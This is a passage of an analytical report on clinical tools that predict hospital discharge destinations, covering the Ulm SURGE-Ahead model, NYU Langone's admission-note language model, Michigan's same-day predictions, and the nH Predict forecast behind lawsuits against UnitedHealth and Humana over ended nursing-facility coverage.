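There is still a case for using hindsight in training labels, because how patients fared is relevant evidence for teaching a model where they should go. The project had planned to use this evidence from the start. *Supporting SURgery with GEriatric Co-Management and AI (SURGE-Ahead)*, its protocol (Leinert, Fotteler et al., 2023), proposed evaluating both the geriatrician's recommendation and the follow-up data as the standard for training. Using the follow-up data this way becomes a problem only when the same data also serve as proof that the labels were right.

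### A vote among simple rules

The model is an ensemble of threshold rules. Each rule checks one measurement against a cut-off, for example whether the patient scored 50 or less on the Barthel Index three days after surgery. The index rates how independently a patient manages everyday activities such as eating, washing and walking, from 0 to 100 (independent). AdaBoost adds the rules one at a time. After each rule, it gives more weight to the patients whom the rules so far have misclassified, so that the next rule corrects some of those errors. The model's prediction is a weighted vote of all the rules, in which the more accurate ones count for more.

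The model has a separate set of rules for each of the six possible pairs of the four destinations, such as home versus geriatric unit or home versus nursing home. The destination with the best overall record across these comparisons ranks first. A final step converts the scores into probabilities.

Kocar and colleagues chose this method so that a physician could trace a suggestion back to particular clinical thresholds and override it if those thresholds didn't fit the patient. They seem to have lost little accuracy by doing so. Two models more complex than theirs matched the geriatricians' recommendations for 80% and 78% of patients, slightly fewer than the simple model did, although the team tuned only the simple model and left the other two on default settings.

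The candidate inputs included whether the patient lived alone, what nursing services they already had, and their official German care level. Kocar and colleagues selected none of these. According to the preprint's supplementary material, the final inputs were age, time to surgery, time in intensive care, the Barthel Index, frailty, the ISAR score and the number of medicines.

For the choice between home and the geriatric unit, the most influential rules were a Barthel Index of 50 or less on the third day after surgery, a score of 5 or more on the Clinical Frailty Scale (the usual threshold for frailty), and a Barthel Index of 60 or less on the first day. Being 88 or older, having a Barthel Index of 65 or less at admission, and taking eight or more medicines also counted. The team condensed these into a points score that staff can add up by hand:

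| | Points |
|---|---|
| Barthel Index of 50 or less on day 3 | 3 |
| Barthel Index of 65 or less at admission | 1 |
| Clinical Frailty Scale of 5 or more | 1 |
| Eight or more medicines | 1 |
| Aged 88 or over | 1 |

A score of four or more points suggests the geriatric unit. This threshold identified 85% of the patients whom the geriatricians would have sent there and correctly ruled out 86% of the others, but the team calculated those figures on the same patients it had used to derive the score.

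The absence of living alone is a little surprising, because the team chose its candidates using the scoping review by Leinert and colleagues, which put social support among the eight topics that best matched the literature. Help at home may still have mattered to the geriatricians. Living alone is only a crude proxy for it, and with 169 patients a strong measure of daily functioning will easily outweigh a weak proxy.

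The team had a somewhat better measure available, the patients' number of social contacts. *Improving post-operative discharge destination prediction of geriatric patients with generative data augmentation* (Golchian, Maier and colleagues, 2026) uses the same patients and reports an average of ten contacts. The July paper doesn't include this item among its candidate inputs. The item was also missing for all 82 patients from a trauma registry whom the team added to its training data.

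Existing care did matter in one of Golchian and colleagues' own models. Patients who already lived in a nursing home had about 16 times the odds of being recommended a nursing home rather than the geriatric unit, compared with patients from assisted living. The range of plausible values was very wide (6 to 97), as expected with so few cases. Even in that model, the Barthel Index at discharge mattered most, but this score is available only when the patient is about to leave, which makes it hard to use for planning. The July model relies on earlier scores, so it is more useful on a ward.

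### Agreement with the geriatricians

To test the model, Kocar and colleagues split the 169 patients into five groups, trained on four of them plus the registry patients, and made predictions for the fifth. They repeated this for each group, so every patient had a prediction from a model trained without that patient. The predictions matched the geriatricians' answers for 138 patients (82%), while the surgical teams' actual decisions matched them for 124 (73%). The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041).

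A confusion matrix sets each prediction against the right answer. Here the rows show what the geriatricians recommended and the columns what the model did:

| Geriatricians | Model: home | Model: geriatric unit | Model: rehabilitation | Model: nursing home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home (79) | 72 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Geriatric unit (75) | 11 | 62 | 0 | 2 |
| Rehabilitation (9) | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Nursing home (6) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

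Nearly all of the model's correct suggestions were for patients the geriatricians would send home or to the geriatric unit. These made up 154 of the 169 patients, and the model got 134 of them right (87%). It got 4 of the other 15 right. The more worrying errors are in the first column, which shows the 86 patients for whom the model suggested home. The geriatricians thought 14 of them needed more inpatient care.

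The comparison with usual care also favours the model. Its developers trained it to reproduce the geriatricians' answers, whereas the surgical teams had to arrange actual discharges. If a surgeon agreed that a patient belonged in the geriatric unit but sent them home because it was full, that counted as a mismatch, while the model could recommend the unit whether or not it had space. The 9-point gap therefore measures how much more closely the model matched the geriatricians than the surgical teams did, and only part of it can reflect better judgement.

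### Why the model missed every rehabilitation case

The model did not recommend rehabilitation for anyone, so it missed all nine patients whom the geriatricians would have sent there. This is hard to see in some of the summary figures. The overall AUC was 0.94, but the AUC for rehabilitation alone was 0.52, close to chance. The negative predictive value for rehabilitation, meaning the share of patients not assigned to it for whom the geriatricians also recommended something else, was 0.95. Any model that never recommends rehabilitation would get that value here, because 160 of the 169 patients had another recommendation.

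One explanation is that nine examples are too few to learn from. Golchian and colleagues enlarged the dataset with registry patients and with synthetic ones, artificial records that statistically resemble the real ones. This raised the accuracy of a simple statistical model from 70% to 81%, but none of their models did well on rehabilitation, where the best result was 25%. They attribute this to the small number of cases, but there were even fewer nursing-home cases, and the July model correctly identified four of those six.

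Kocar and colleagues looked at the nine patients again and found a better explanation. For three, the geriatricians had chosen rehabilitation only because a bed was available. Otherwise these patients would probably have gone home to wait for one. For another five, they worried about care after discharge, so they advised keeping the patient in hospital until a rehabilitation bed became available. Without that worry, they would probably have recommended home or the geriatric unit.

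So at least eight of the nine decisions depended on facts the model was not given. A live list of vacancies could in principle solve the bed problem, though a model trained on last year's vacancies would be little use this year. Worries about care after discharge are harder to address, because someone has to find out what the family can do before it can be recorded. The researchers conclude that the choice of rehabilitation depends largely on circumstances, that health records cannot reliably predict it, and that "AI should not dictate these decisions".

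They add that the problem doesn't affect the model's validity for other decisions. This is too generous. A geriatrician who worries that nobody will help a patient wash at home would presumably also hesitate between home and the geriatric unit, and the model has no information about that worry in either case. The missing information may matter less for that choice, because physical function usually settles it, but some of the 11 patients whom the model would have sent home instead of to the unit may have raised the same worry.

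### The least certain 15%

The protocol leaves the decision to the surgeon and requires the dashboard to mark its output as a suggestion and display the model's uncertainty. The July paper adds that the software will refer a case to a geriatrician when the model's highest probability is low. Kocar and colleagues simulated this by setting aside the 15% of patients with the least certain predictions. Agreement on the remaining patients rose to 85%.

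Fifteen percent of 169 patients is about 25, which leaves 144. If the model's recommendation matches the geriatricians' for 85% of those, it differs for about 22.

| | Patients | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to a geriatrician | 25 | about 9 |
| Not referred | 144 | about 22 |
| All | 169 | 31 |

More than a third of the referred patients had a wrong prediction, compared with about 15% of the rest, so the referrals are well targeted. But roughly 70% of the errors were among patients who would not be referred. Even if the geriatrician got all 25 referred patients right, overall agreement would rise only to about 87%. Referring more patients would catch more errors but take up more of the geriatricians' time, which the project is trying to save. The researchers chose the 15% referral threshold by clinical judgement and say the best threshold is still unknown.

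A higher threshold would not make up for missing social information. Suppose 100 patients have the same age, frailty, Barthel scores and medicines. The geriatricians recommend home for the 92 who have reliable help there, and further inpatient care for the 8 who have nobody. A well-calibrated model without this social information gives each patient a 92% chance of a home recommendation. That is correct for the group, but it is high enough that the geriatrician would see none of the 100, including the 8 for whom home is the wrong answer. Someone who knew which patients had help at home would put the chance near 100% for the 92 and near zero for the 8.

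The model's probability describes patients who share the same inputs. Imagine that Ruth had broken her hip instead of catching pneumonia, and that by the third day she scored 70 on the Barthel Index. She is 79, takes six medicines and falls just short of the frailty threshold, so she gets no points on the simplified score, and the model would probably suggest home with a fairly high probability. If Anna then rings the ward to say that she can't come after all, the probability stays the same because none of the inputs have changed.

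Among patients for whom the model disagreed with the geriatricians, 60% lived alone, compared with 43% of the others. A higher share is what one would expect if the model lacked information about help at home, but the first group had only about 30 patients, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Missing measurements can have a similar effect. The dashboard replaces a missing value with an average or the most common value from the training data, according to the supplement by Kocar and colleagues. Golchian and colleagues point out that filling a gap with a single value ignores the uncertainty about the true value. A weak patient whom nobody had time to assess on day 3 could therefore get an average Barthel score and a confident suggestion to go home.

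A second trigger could help with both problems. Staff could ask for a review whenever an important measurement is missing or nobody has established who will help at home, even when the model's probability is high. The plan in the July paper relies only on the model's uncertainty.

### One hospital and an unfinished trial

Kocar and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and expect performance elsewhere to be lower. All 169 test patients came from one hospital. The team tried all 960 combinations of four settings and kept the one that did best on the test patients. Choosing a model this way usually overestimates its performance, and with a lead of only 14 patients over usual care, a small overestimate could be enough to produce a significant result. The team marked the item on fairness between groups of patients as not applicable on the reporting checklist for such studies.

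No social worker helped to set the labels either. In Germany, hospital social services help to arrange care after discharge, and Uihlein, Beissel and colleagues (2024), in *Expectations and Requirements of Surgical Staff*, describe the ideal decision as one that physicians, patients, relatives, nurses, therapists and social services discuss together. The Ulm labels came from two geriatricians. They took patients' wishes into account, but the model did not receive those wishes as an input. Bowles's experts, from four professions, often failed to agree. When two geriatricians settle on a single answer, the label does not record any such doubt, and a social worker might have thought differently about what a family could manage.

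The intervention trial is meant to test whether the advice helps patients. Universitätsklinikum Ulm's project page, *Komplexe Interventionen & Digitale Geriatrie*, describes a one-year test of the dashboard in the same three surgical departments. The trial was under way by December 2025 and still running when the July paper came out, and no results appear to be public yet. The team intended to use the original 169 patients as a comparison group for later interventions. If the trial relies mainly on that comparison, it will have the same weakness as the before-and-after study of D2S2.

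## NYU Langone: predicting nursing-facility discharge from admission notes

Researchers at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, built a tool that predicts from the physician's admission note whether a patient will be discharged to a skilled nursing facility. They wanted staff to start planning earlier, because some patients are medically ready to leave but have no safe place to go. The training labels came from hospital records, which show where each past patient went, whereas the geriatricians at Ulm had to visit 169 patients to produce theirs.

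### Two steps and nine models

The admission note, called the history and physical, records why the patient was admitted. It may also cover memory, daily functioning and home life, but much of it concerns immediate treatment. In the first step, the researchers had ChatGPT extract any information in the note on seven risk factors, including living situation and ability to perform daily tasks, and arrange it as a short "AI Risk Snapshot". They chose the factors based on earlier studies, discussions with physicians and nurse case managers, and their own experience on medical wards. The snapshots were 94% shorter than the notes, according to NYU Langone's first account, from January 2026.

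In the second step, a different language model predicts the destination. According to a later account from NYU Langone Health, the researchers trained nine models on the notes and snapshots of 3,000 patients and tested them on another 1,000 whose destinations they knew. The models did better with the snapshots than with the full notes, and the best one was 88% accurate.

Nearly all of the full notes, however, were too long for the models to process, so the models presumably used only part of each one. The result is therefore good evidence that summaries work better than truncated notes, but weaker evidence that they work better than whole notes, which newer models could process at once.

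The researchers also asked nurse case managers to read the snapshots, without the model's predictions, and judge whether each patient had gone to a nursing facility. Nurses were 13.5 times more likely to flag a patient if the model had given that patient a high score. Hiding the predictions kept the nurses from simply agreeing with them, but the nurses and the model had the same few lines of text. Their agreement suggests that the model interprets a snapshot much as a nurse would. It doesn't show whether the snapshot left out something important. To check that, the nurses would have had to read the whole chart or meet the patient.

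### Is 88% a lot?

About 15% of NYU Langone's inpatients go to a skilled nursing facility. If the test group had the same mix, a tool that predicted "home" for everyone would have been right 85% of the time, three points below the best model's accuracy.

Those three points could still be useful, depending on which mistakes the tool still makes. The table shows 1,000 patients, 150 of whom go to a facility. The error counts for tools A and B are assumptions, chosen so that both tools are 88% accurate.

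| | "Home" for everyone | Tool A (assumed) | Tool B (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility patients flagged | 0 | 60 | 120 |
| Facility patients missed | 150 | 90 | 30 |
| Home patients flagged by mistake | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| Correct predictions | 850 | 880 | 880 |
| Share of flags that are correct | no flags | 67% | 57% |

Tool A misses most of the patients it is meant to find, while Tool B finds four in five but raises 60 more false alarms. Neither of NYU Langone's accounts reports missed patients and false alarms separately, or gives the share of test patients who went to a facility. If half of them had, always predicting "home" would have been right 50% of the time, and 88% would be impressive.

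*Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of this problem. One of its models for predicting who would go home the day after spine surgery had an accuracy of 78% on 392 patients, but identified none of the 88 who did go home that day. The NYU model is very unlikely to be that bad, given how well its scores matched the nurses' judgements, but accuracy alone could not rule it out.

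### Words that give away the answer

The most predictive terms in the NYU notes were "nursing home" and "SAR" (subacute rehabilitation, which skilled nursing facilities provide). Others were "weakness", "fall", "dementia", "rehab" and "AMS" (altered mental status). Weakness and falls are reasons a patient might need a facility. "Nursing home" may be closer to the outcome being predicted, because a physician may write it about a patient who already lives in one or is expected to go to one.

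In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, Goodman, Robinson and colleagues (2025) checked 2,087 notes from 13 Maryland hospitals for a stay in a nursing home, assisted living or similar facility during the previous year. They found such stays in 7% of notes from general inpatients and 5% of notes from intensive-care patients. Among the general inpatients with such a stay, the language model GPT-4 Turbo identified 97% from the notes, while the record's coded field for where a patient came from identified only a third.

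This is an argument for using notes, since they hold facts that the coded fields miss. But it also suggests that some of the NYU model's accuracy may come from patients returning to the facilities they came from. If something like 7% of patients arrive with a recent facility stay and 15% leave for a facility, these returns could make up a fair share of the correct predictions. The Maryland figure includes assisted living, so the overlap is only a rough guess. A correct prediction for a long-term resident is nearly useless, because the staff who arranged the transfer already know where she lives. The prediction also does not distinguish her return to her own room from three weeks of therapy for someone like Ruth, who came from home. Testing the model only on patients who came from home would show how much it adds for the cases that are hard to plan.

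Some admission notes already contain the discharge plan. In the general-inpatient group, GPT-4 Turbo wrongly classed 21 patients as having had a recent stay, and three of them had notes in which the physician recommended future rehabilitation or assisted living. Such a recommendation would be very useful to a model trained to predict discharge, but the physician who wrote it would learn nothing from the prediction.

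Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, examined how far a model can depend on words about discharge. They used notes from 1,956 spine surgery stays, excluding any dated after the point of prediction. The model still relied heavily on "discharge", its abbreviation "dc" and phrases about timing, because surgeons often write on the day of the operation that they expect the patient to leave tomorrow. The researchers then masked the most influential of these words in the training notes and retrained the model. The retrained model gave more cautious and better calibrated probabilities, but it caught fewer next-day discharges and did not consistently rank patients better.

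Cho and colleagues concede that some of the masked words reflected legitimate planning. Whether a model should use them depends on what its predictions are for. A forecast based partly on physicians' plans is useful to a bed manager who wants to know how many patients will need a facility next week, but a physician who is still deciding needs information that isn't already in their own note.

### What a past destination records

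The same distinction applies to the training label. Records of where patients actually went are plentiful and easy to collect. They also reflect the obstacles that discharge planners face, which a forecast of next week's paperwork must take into account. But the January account from NYU Langone describes the model as predicting "the need for skilled nursing care", which these labels don't measure.

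Insurance affects where patients go after discharge in the United States, as it does in Zurich. *Insurance Status and Quality of Care in Infective Endocarditis*, a US study of patients with an infection of the heart's lining or valves, found that 37.7% of the uninsured had a routine discharge home, compared with 24.3% of the insured. The researchers think the likely reason is limited access to facilities. The uninsured patients were also younger and had fewer other illnesses, so more of them would go home anyway. But they stayed in hospital longer, and 22.2% left against medical advice, compared with 5.5% of the insured, so leaving was often not a sign that the patient was doing well. *Factors Associated With Continuum of Acute to Postacute Care in Stroke* (July 2026) also finds that discharge patterns vary with insurance, race and geography.

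Suppose an uninsured man needs a nursing facility, but none will take him, so he goes to stay on a friend's sofa. His label in the training data is "home". A model trained on enough cases like his will give the next patient whose note mentions a friend's sofa a low score for nursing-facility discharge. Staff who trust that score will not start looking for a place, even though the search takes longest for patients like this.

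Patients with different types of insurance may go to the same destination but stay there for different lengths of time. In *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries*, Roy, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) compared traditional Medicare with Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run the benefits. Among matched patients, Medicare Advantage was associated with a 0.8-point higher chance of going to a skilled nursing facility, but with stays there that were 6.3 days shorter. A label that records only the destination would not capture the difference in length of stay.

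Labels can also go out of date. In the same study, the share of patients going to a skilled nursing facility fell from about 23% in 2015 to 16% in 2021, under both kinds of insurance. The pandemic may explain part of the fall, since many people avoided nursing facilities then. A model trained on the 2015 destinations would have overestimated how many patients went to facilities in 2021.

The local supply of nursing-facility places also matters. Prusynski, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Skilled Nursing Facility Network Capacity and Hospital Length of Stay*, mapped transfers from US hospitals to skilled nursing facilities in 2018 and 2019. The typical urban hospital sent patients to 15 facilities and the typical rural hospital to three. Hospital stays were 3.5% shorter when an area's facilities had one more hour of nursing staff per patient per day, but the share of beds in use made no significant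 difference, suggesting that empty beds are of little use without enough nurses. The study covered only patients who reached a facility, so it missed those who went home because no facility would accept them. Discharge records don't distinguish these patients from those who went home because they were well enough. The predictions of a model trained in New York would also reflect New York's supply of facilities, even if a rural hospital adopted it.

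Family resources affect discharge destination much more for some patients than for others. Among the Swiss stroke patients, those who lived alone were much more likely to go to a nursing home. The review *Social and Health Conditions That Drive the Need and Demand* cites a study of 48,146 people who had a hip or knee replacement, in which living alone raised the chance of a nursing-home discharge by only 0.6 percentage points. People usually book a joint replacement months ahead, so unlike stroke patients they have time to arrange help, and those who can't may put off the operation.

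### If the physician never asked about Anna

Ruth arrives at night, short of breath. The physician writes that she is 79, lives alone, walks with a frame and has pneumonia. ChatGPT can condense this note accurately, and the snapshot will include that she lives alone and has trouble walking. Anna won't be in it because the physician didn't mention her.

Language models now extract facts from notes very well. When Goodman and colleagues rechecked 41 apparent false alarms by GPT-4 Turbo in intensive-care notes, they found that the human reviewers had been wrong in 35 of them. The explanations they checked by hand contained no factual errors, although in one the model had assumed where an accident happened. The note is therefore more likely than the model to be the weak point. *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records*, from Nantes University Hospital,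 reports that social facts are often missing even from free text. It attributes this to clinicians not realizing that these facts matter, feeling uncomfortable asking about them, and lacking time.

The snapshot and the score would therefore be the same whether Anna had agreed to stay or refused. Summarizing can also lose information, since a line such as "daughter works nights" is kept only if ChatGPT classifies it as relevant to one of the seven factors. Marking each missing factor as "not documented" in the snapshot would at least show the case manager what to ask about. William Small, the physician who led the study, argues that the summary helps staff judge whether to trust a prediction. It does when it contains a mistake they can spot, but it is much harder for them to notice that the summary leaves out a daughter.

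### Michigan's same-day predictions

Bell, Guzman and colleagues at the University of Michigan used a language model for a different task, predicting whether a patient would leave the hospital that day. In *Large Language Models for the Prediction of Hospital Discharge* (June 2026), they used Llama 3.3-70B, a 2024 model, on 1,000 inpatients. They gave it the notes from the previous day up to 6 a.m. and told it to answer yes or no and explain its answer.

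Four reviewers then examined 202 errors. In 178, the model had predicted that the patient would stay, but the patient left. In the other 24, it had predicted a discharge that didn't happen. If these were all of its errors, which Bell and colleagues don't state, the model was right about 80% of the time. If one patient in five left that day, predicting "stays" for everyone would also have been right 80% of the time.

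The model missed discharges mostly because it was too cautious. It gave too much weight to events early in the stay and to the complexity of the surgery, and too little to the patient's current condition. It also failed to distinguish problems that need hospital care from those a clinic can manage. The 24 false predictions of discharge occurred because the model did not account for the discharge protocols of particular specialties, the notes were thin or out of date, or the patient was medically ready but did not want to leave.

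The two studies can't be ranked by their scores because they predict different things, but they suggest opposite risks. The NYU researchers trained their models on local outcomes, so the models learned the hospital's habits along with its patients' needs. The Michigan team appears to have used its model without such training, and it made mistakes that anyone who knew the wards would have avoided. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (2025) also found that locally trained models predicted better than language models. Newer language models have narrowed this gap, at least for text. *ClinicRealm* (2026) reports that they do well at predicting death and readmission from clinical notes, so the Michigan errors shouldn't be taken as the limit of what current models can do. Even a better model, however, could not take a patient's reluctance to leave into account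 if nobody had written it down.

### Five days in the record system

NYU Langone has since added its tool to Epic, its electronic record system, as an option for internal medicine patients. Small says the tool is most useful early in a stay, and its prediction expires after five days so that staff don't act on old information. This is a good precaution because by day eight Ruth may be walking to the bathroom alone or may have become much weaker. The Michigan model, which gave too much weight to early events, shows the risk of relying on old information.

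A time limit on predictions works only for information that goes out of date slowly. If a family's plans change on the second day, the old prediction can stay on the screen for several more days. Predictions that also expired after events such as a therapist's assessment or a conversation with the family would avoid this, provided that someone records the event.

The team is also adding notes from the emergency department, physical therapists and wound care nurses, and Small says the next version is already more accurate. Therapists often ask about stairs and help at home, so their notes could supply some of the missing information. But therapists also often recommend a destination, and part of the improvement may come from the model using that recommendation. Small does not list social workers' notes, where Anna's answer would most likely appear.

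Small hopes to run a randomized trial that displays the prediction for some patients and hides it for others. This would be a clear improvement on the before-and-after studies of D2S2 and DIRECT, but Bowles's group objected to randomizing patients on the same ward, and that objection would apply here too. As of early December 2026, NYU Langone does not appear to have published any results from the trial or from using the prediction on its wards.

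The trial should measure days of delay, readmissions and whether patients went where they wanted to go, rather than judge the tool by how often its displayed predictions come true. If a high score leads a case manager to request a facility bed on day two, the patient becomes more likely to go there, and the prediction looks more accurate than it was.

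## nH Predict: an insurer's forecast of how long care should last

A forecast is more likely to be self-fulfilling when the company using it also decides how long to pay for care. nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, forecasts what care a patient will need after hospital and how long that care should last. naviHealth manages post-acute care for Medicare Advantage insurers, which cover about half of the people in Medicare. UnitedHealth Group, the parent company of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in 2020 for $2.5 billion. Humana, another large insurer, has contracted with naviHealth since 2017.

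The hospital tools described so far advise where a patient should go. nH Predict matters most once the patient is in a skilled nursing facility and someone must decide when the insurer will stop paying. A patient notified that coverage is ending can appeal, pay privately or leave.

### What goes into the forecast

The fullest public list of nH Predict's inputs comes from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth over the tool. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), which relies on reporting by the news site STAT, the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million. It then estimates the patient's medical needs, length of stay and target discharge date.

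The list does not include caregiver support, income or the patient's wishes. It may be incomplete, since in January 2026 UnitedHealth was still refusing to hand over documents about how naviHealth developed the tool. But if it is right, nH Predict would account for Ruth living alone but not for whether Anna has agreed to stay with her. A mistake in the record of her living situation would also be hard to correct. The plaintiffs allege that employees refuse to give patients and doctors the tool's report when they ask for it, calling it proprietary.

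*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient who entered a skilled nursing facility on June 3, 2019. The nH Predict sheet projected 16.6 days of care, based on "similar patients". According to the patient's attorney, naviHealth issued a denial of coverage on day 17. One case cannot show that the forecast caused the denial, but the timing is what one would expect if staff treated the forecast as an end date.

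Suppose 16.6 days was the average of ten earlier stays, which lasted 8, 10, 11, 13, 14, 16, 18, 21, 25 and 30 days. A facility could use that average to estimate when a bed will come free. But ending payment at the average would cut four of the ten stays short, one of them by about 13 days. The average also doesn't show which four patients need longer, though a therapist who had worked with them might know.

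The length of past stays may also be poor evidence of what patients needed. Roy and colleagues found that Medicare Advantage patients had shorter nursing-facility stays than similar patients in traditional Medicare. If naviHealth's database includes stays that ended because an insurer stopped paying, the tool will treat those shortened stays as normal recovery times. If staff then end new stays on the forecast date, later versions will be trained on records that match the forecast almost perfectly.

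### The two lawsuits

The families of two patients who had died, one of them Gene Lokken, sued UnitedHealth in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023. The amended complaint has eight plaintiffs. A month after the first suit, JoAnne Barrows and Susan Hagood filed a *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against Humana in Kentucky. Both groups allege that their insurers used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement, and want to represent everyone in a similar position.

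The plaintiffs' most important allegation is that naviHealth set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast number of days, and disciplined and fired employees who departed from the forecast, even when a patient needed more care. Both complaints cite STAT's reporting for this. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of health insurers, describes the 1% figure as a 2023 target that appeared in naviHealth's internal documents. There is less public evidence about discipline. In January 2026 UnitedHealth was refusing to produce any disciplinary records, arguing that they were irrelevant, privileged and confidential.

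### What happened to JoAnne Barrows

Barrows was 86 when she fell at home and broke her leg in November 2021. Her side gives this account of what followed. Her doctors put the leg in a cast and told her to put no weight on it for six weeks. She entered a rehabilitation facility on November 26, and on December 9 Humana told her that it would stop paying in two days. She was bedridden, had a catheter, and could not put weight on the leg for another four weeks.

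Her family appealed and lost. They paid for the facility themselves until they could no longer afford it, then moved her to a cheaper assisted living facility. The care there was poor and her condition got worse, so on December 22 they took her home. She still could not use the leg or get to the toilet without help.

In earlier examples, financial strain was a fact about the patient that a tool might include or leave out. In Barrows's case, if the account is accurate, the coverage decision created the strain, which determined where she went. She moved twice in 11 days, although her leg needed the same care throughout. Her discharge records might still look like a success because they would show a short stay in rehabilitation and a return home before Christmas.

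Ending coverage moves a large cost from the insurer to the family. Lokken's family says it paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for about a year. Insurers receive a set payment for each member, so they save money when a patient moves to cheaper care. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations calculated that in 2022 traditional Medicare paid an average of $14,650 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility and $1,907 for 30 days of home health visits.

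Housing matters too. Another plaintiff, Frank Perry, says he had to stay in a hotel when his coverage ended because he could not climb the stairs to his apartment. His therapy had not yet covered stairs. Ruth, who also lives up a flight of stairs, could have the same problem even if a forecast of her recovery time was right for most people of her age and condition.

Lawyers chose these plaintiffs because their stories were bad, so the complaints can't show how often such things happen.

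### UnitedHealth's reply

naviHealth's spokesperson, Aaron Albright, told reporters for CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. Albright called it "a guide" to help inform providers about the care a patient may need, and said that coverage decisions depend on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

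In court answers quoted in the *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), UnitedHealth states that staff use nH Predict only to plan care after a patient has entered a skilled nursing facility. It says that medical directors, of whom there were 130, decide whether to issue a notice that coverage will end.

Part of this conflicts with a January 2022 presentation about naviHealth. Its notes describe a care coordinator completing nH Predict while the patient is still in hospital, "to determine optimal" placement. UnitedHealthcare told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the document is wrong if it suggests that the tool decided admissions. Nobody has established who wrote the notes, so it is unclear whether staff used the forecast before admission.

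UnitedHealth could be telling the truth about how stays end and the plaintiffs could still have a point, because even if a medical director signs every notice, the forecast may determine when someone asks for the signature. According to the plaintiffs, care coordinators do most of the work with nH Predict, recommend when to issue a notice, and are judged on how closely they follow the forecast. UnitedHealth agreed to produce the performance measures for medical directors who handle nursing-facility cases, but not those for the coordinators.

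### How a target can empty human review

A hypothetical coordinator has 20 patients, each with a forecast stay of 17 days. The forecasts add up to 340 days, so a 1% target allows 3.4 extra days across all 20. On day 15 the coordinator learns that one of the patients, Ruth, still can't get to the bathroom at night, and that Anna can't come until day 27.

If Ruth stays ten extra days and everyone else leaves on schedule, the total is 350 days, or 2.9% over the forecast. To get back within 1%, the coordinator would have to cut a total of 6.6 days from the other 19 patients' stays. The coordinator can therefore override the forecast for Ruth, but doing so will either shorten other patients' stays or hurt the coordinator's own performance record. The complaints do not specify whether the target applied to an average or to each patient. A per-patient target would be much stricter, because 1% of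 17 days is about four hours.

Human review of a forecast is useful because the reviewer may know something the software doesn't, as this coordinator does about Anna and the bathroom. A target of this kind penalizes her only when such knowledge changes the decision. If she follows the forecast, she avoids the penalty, but her review has made no difference. An insurer could therefore employ hundreds of conscientious reviewers, state truthfully that a human made every decision, and still end stays on almost the same dates the software would have chosen alone.

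A second reviewer may not solve the problem. The medical director may be free to disagree, but presumably relies on a file the coordinator helped prepare. If the coordinator has learned that family circumstances will not change the outcome, she has little reason to ring Anna or write down what she says. The director would then see a file that looks complete and approve it in good faith.

A target also makes agreement between staff and software hard to interpret. If experienced reviewers accept 98% of a tool's forecasts, that is normally some evidence that the forecasts are good, but reviewers whose jobs depend on agreement may accept them only to keep their jobs. Comparing how often staff departed from the forecast before and after the target was introduced would help to distinguish between these explanations. The plaintiffs have asked for records of performance expectations and discipline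 over time, including some from before UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth in July 2019.

Insurers have a legitimate reason to look closely at long stays. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans*, a critic of the government's reports on denials cites an estimate that traditional Medicare paid inpatient rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion in 2013 for care that was not reasonable and necessary. But an insurer could ask staff to explain long stays without requiring them to match a forecast so closely.

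### The "90% error rate"

The Minnesota plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate because patients win more than 90% of appeals. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the other 9,980 denials would never be reviewed on appeal.

If every reversed denial was wrong, at least 18 of the 10,000 denials (0.18%) were wrong. If all the untested denials were wrong too, the share would be 99.98%. The plaintiffs' numbers are consistent with any share in between, so they do not establish that 90% of the denials were wrong.

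The 20 people who appeal are unlikely to be typical. Those with the strongest cases may be the most likely to appeal, which would make the 90% too high for denials in general. But an appeal takes energy, knowledge and often somebody to help. When UnitedHealthcare refused to pay for Perry's inpatient rehabilitation in 2023, his wife, a physician, phoned to dispute the decision, and the company eventually agreed to pay. Ruth is ill and her daughter works nights, so Ruth might never appeal, however strong her case. It's hard to know which effect is larger.

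A reversal on appeal doesn't prove that the original forecast was wrong. The appeal may have included new medical records, or the insurer may have decided that paying was cheaper than arguing. The plaintiffs allege that when a case reaches an administrative law judge, UnitedHealth usually defaults or agrees to pay. If so, those reversals are better evidence of its legal strategy than of the tool's accuracy. Patients also have no reason to appeal when a forecast is too generous. Measuring the tool's error rate would require comparing its forecasts with the care each patient needed, including patients who never received a denial.

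A more basic problem with the 0.2% figure is that the complaint's footnote attributes it to a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021, which are a different kind of insurance. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), has better figures. The office examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities that 19 Medicare Advantage organizations handled in June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those appealed.

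| Of 10,000 denials | Plaintiffs' figures | Inspector general's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 20 | 1,800 |
| Reversed | 18 | 1,710 |
| Upheld | 2 | 90 |
| Never appealed | 9,980 | 8,200 |

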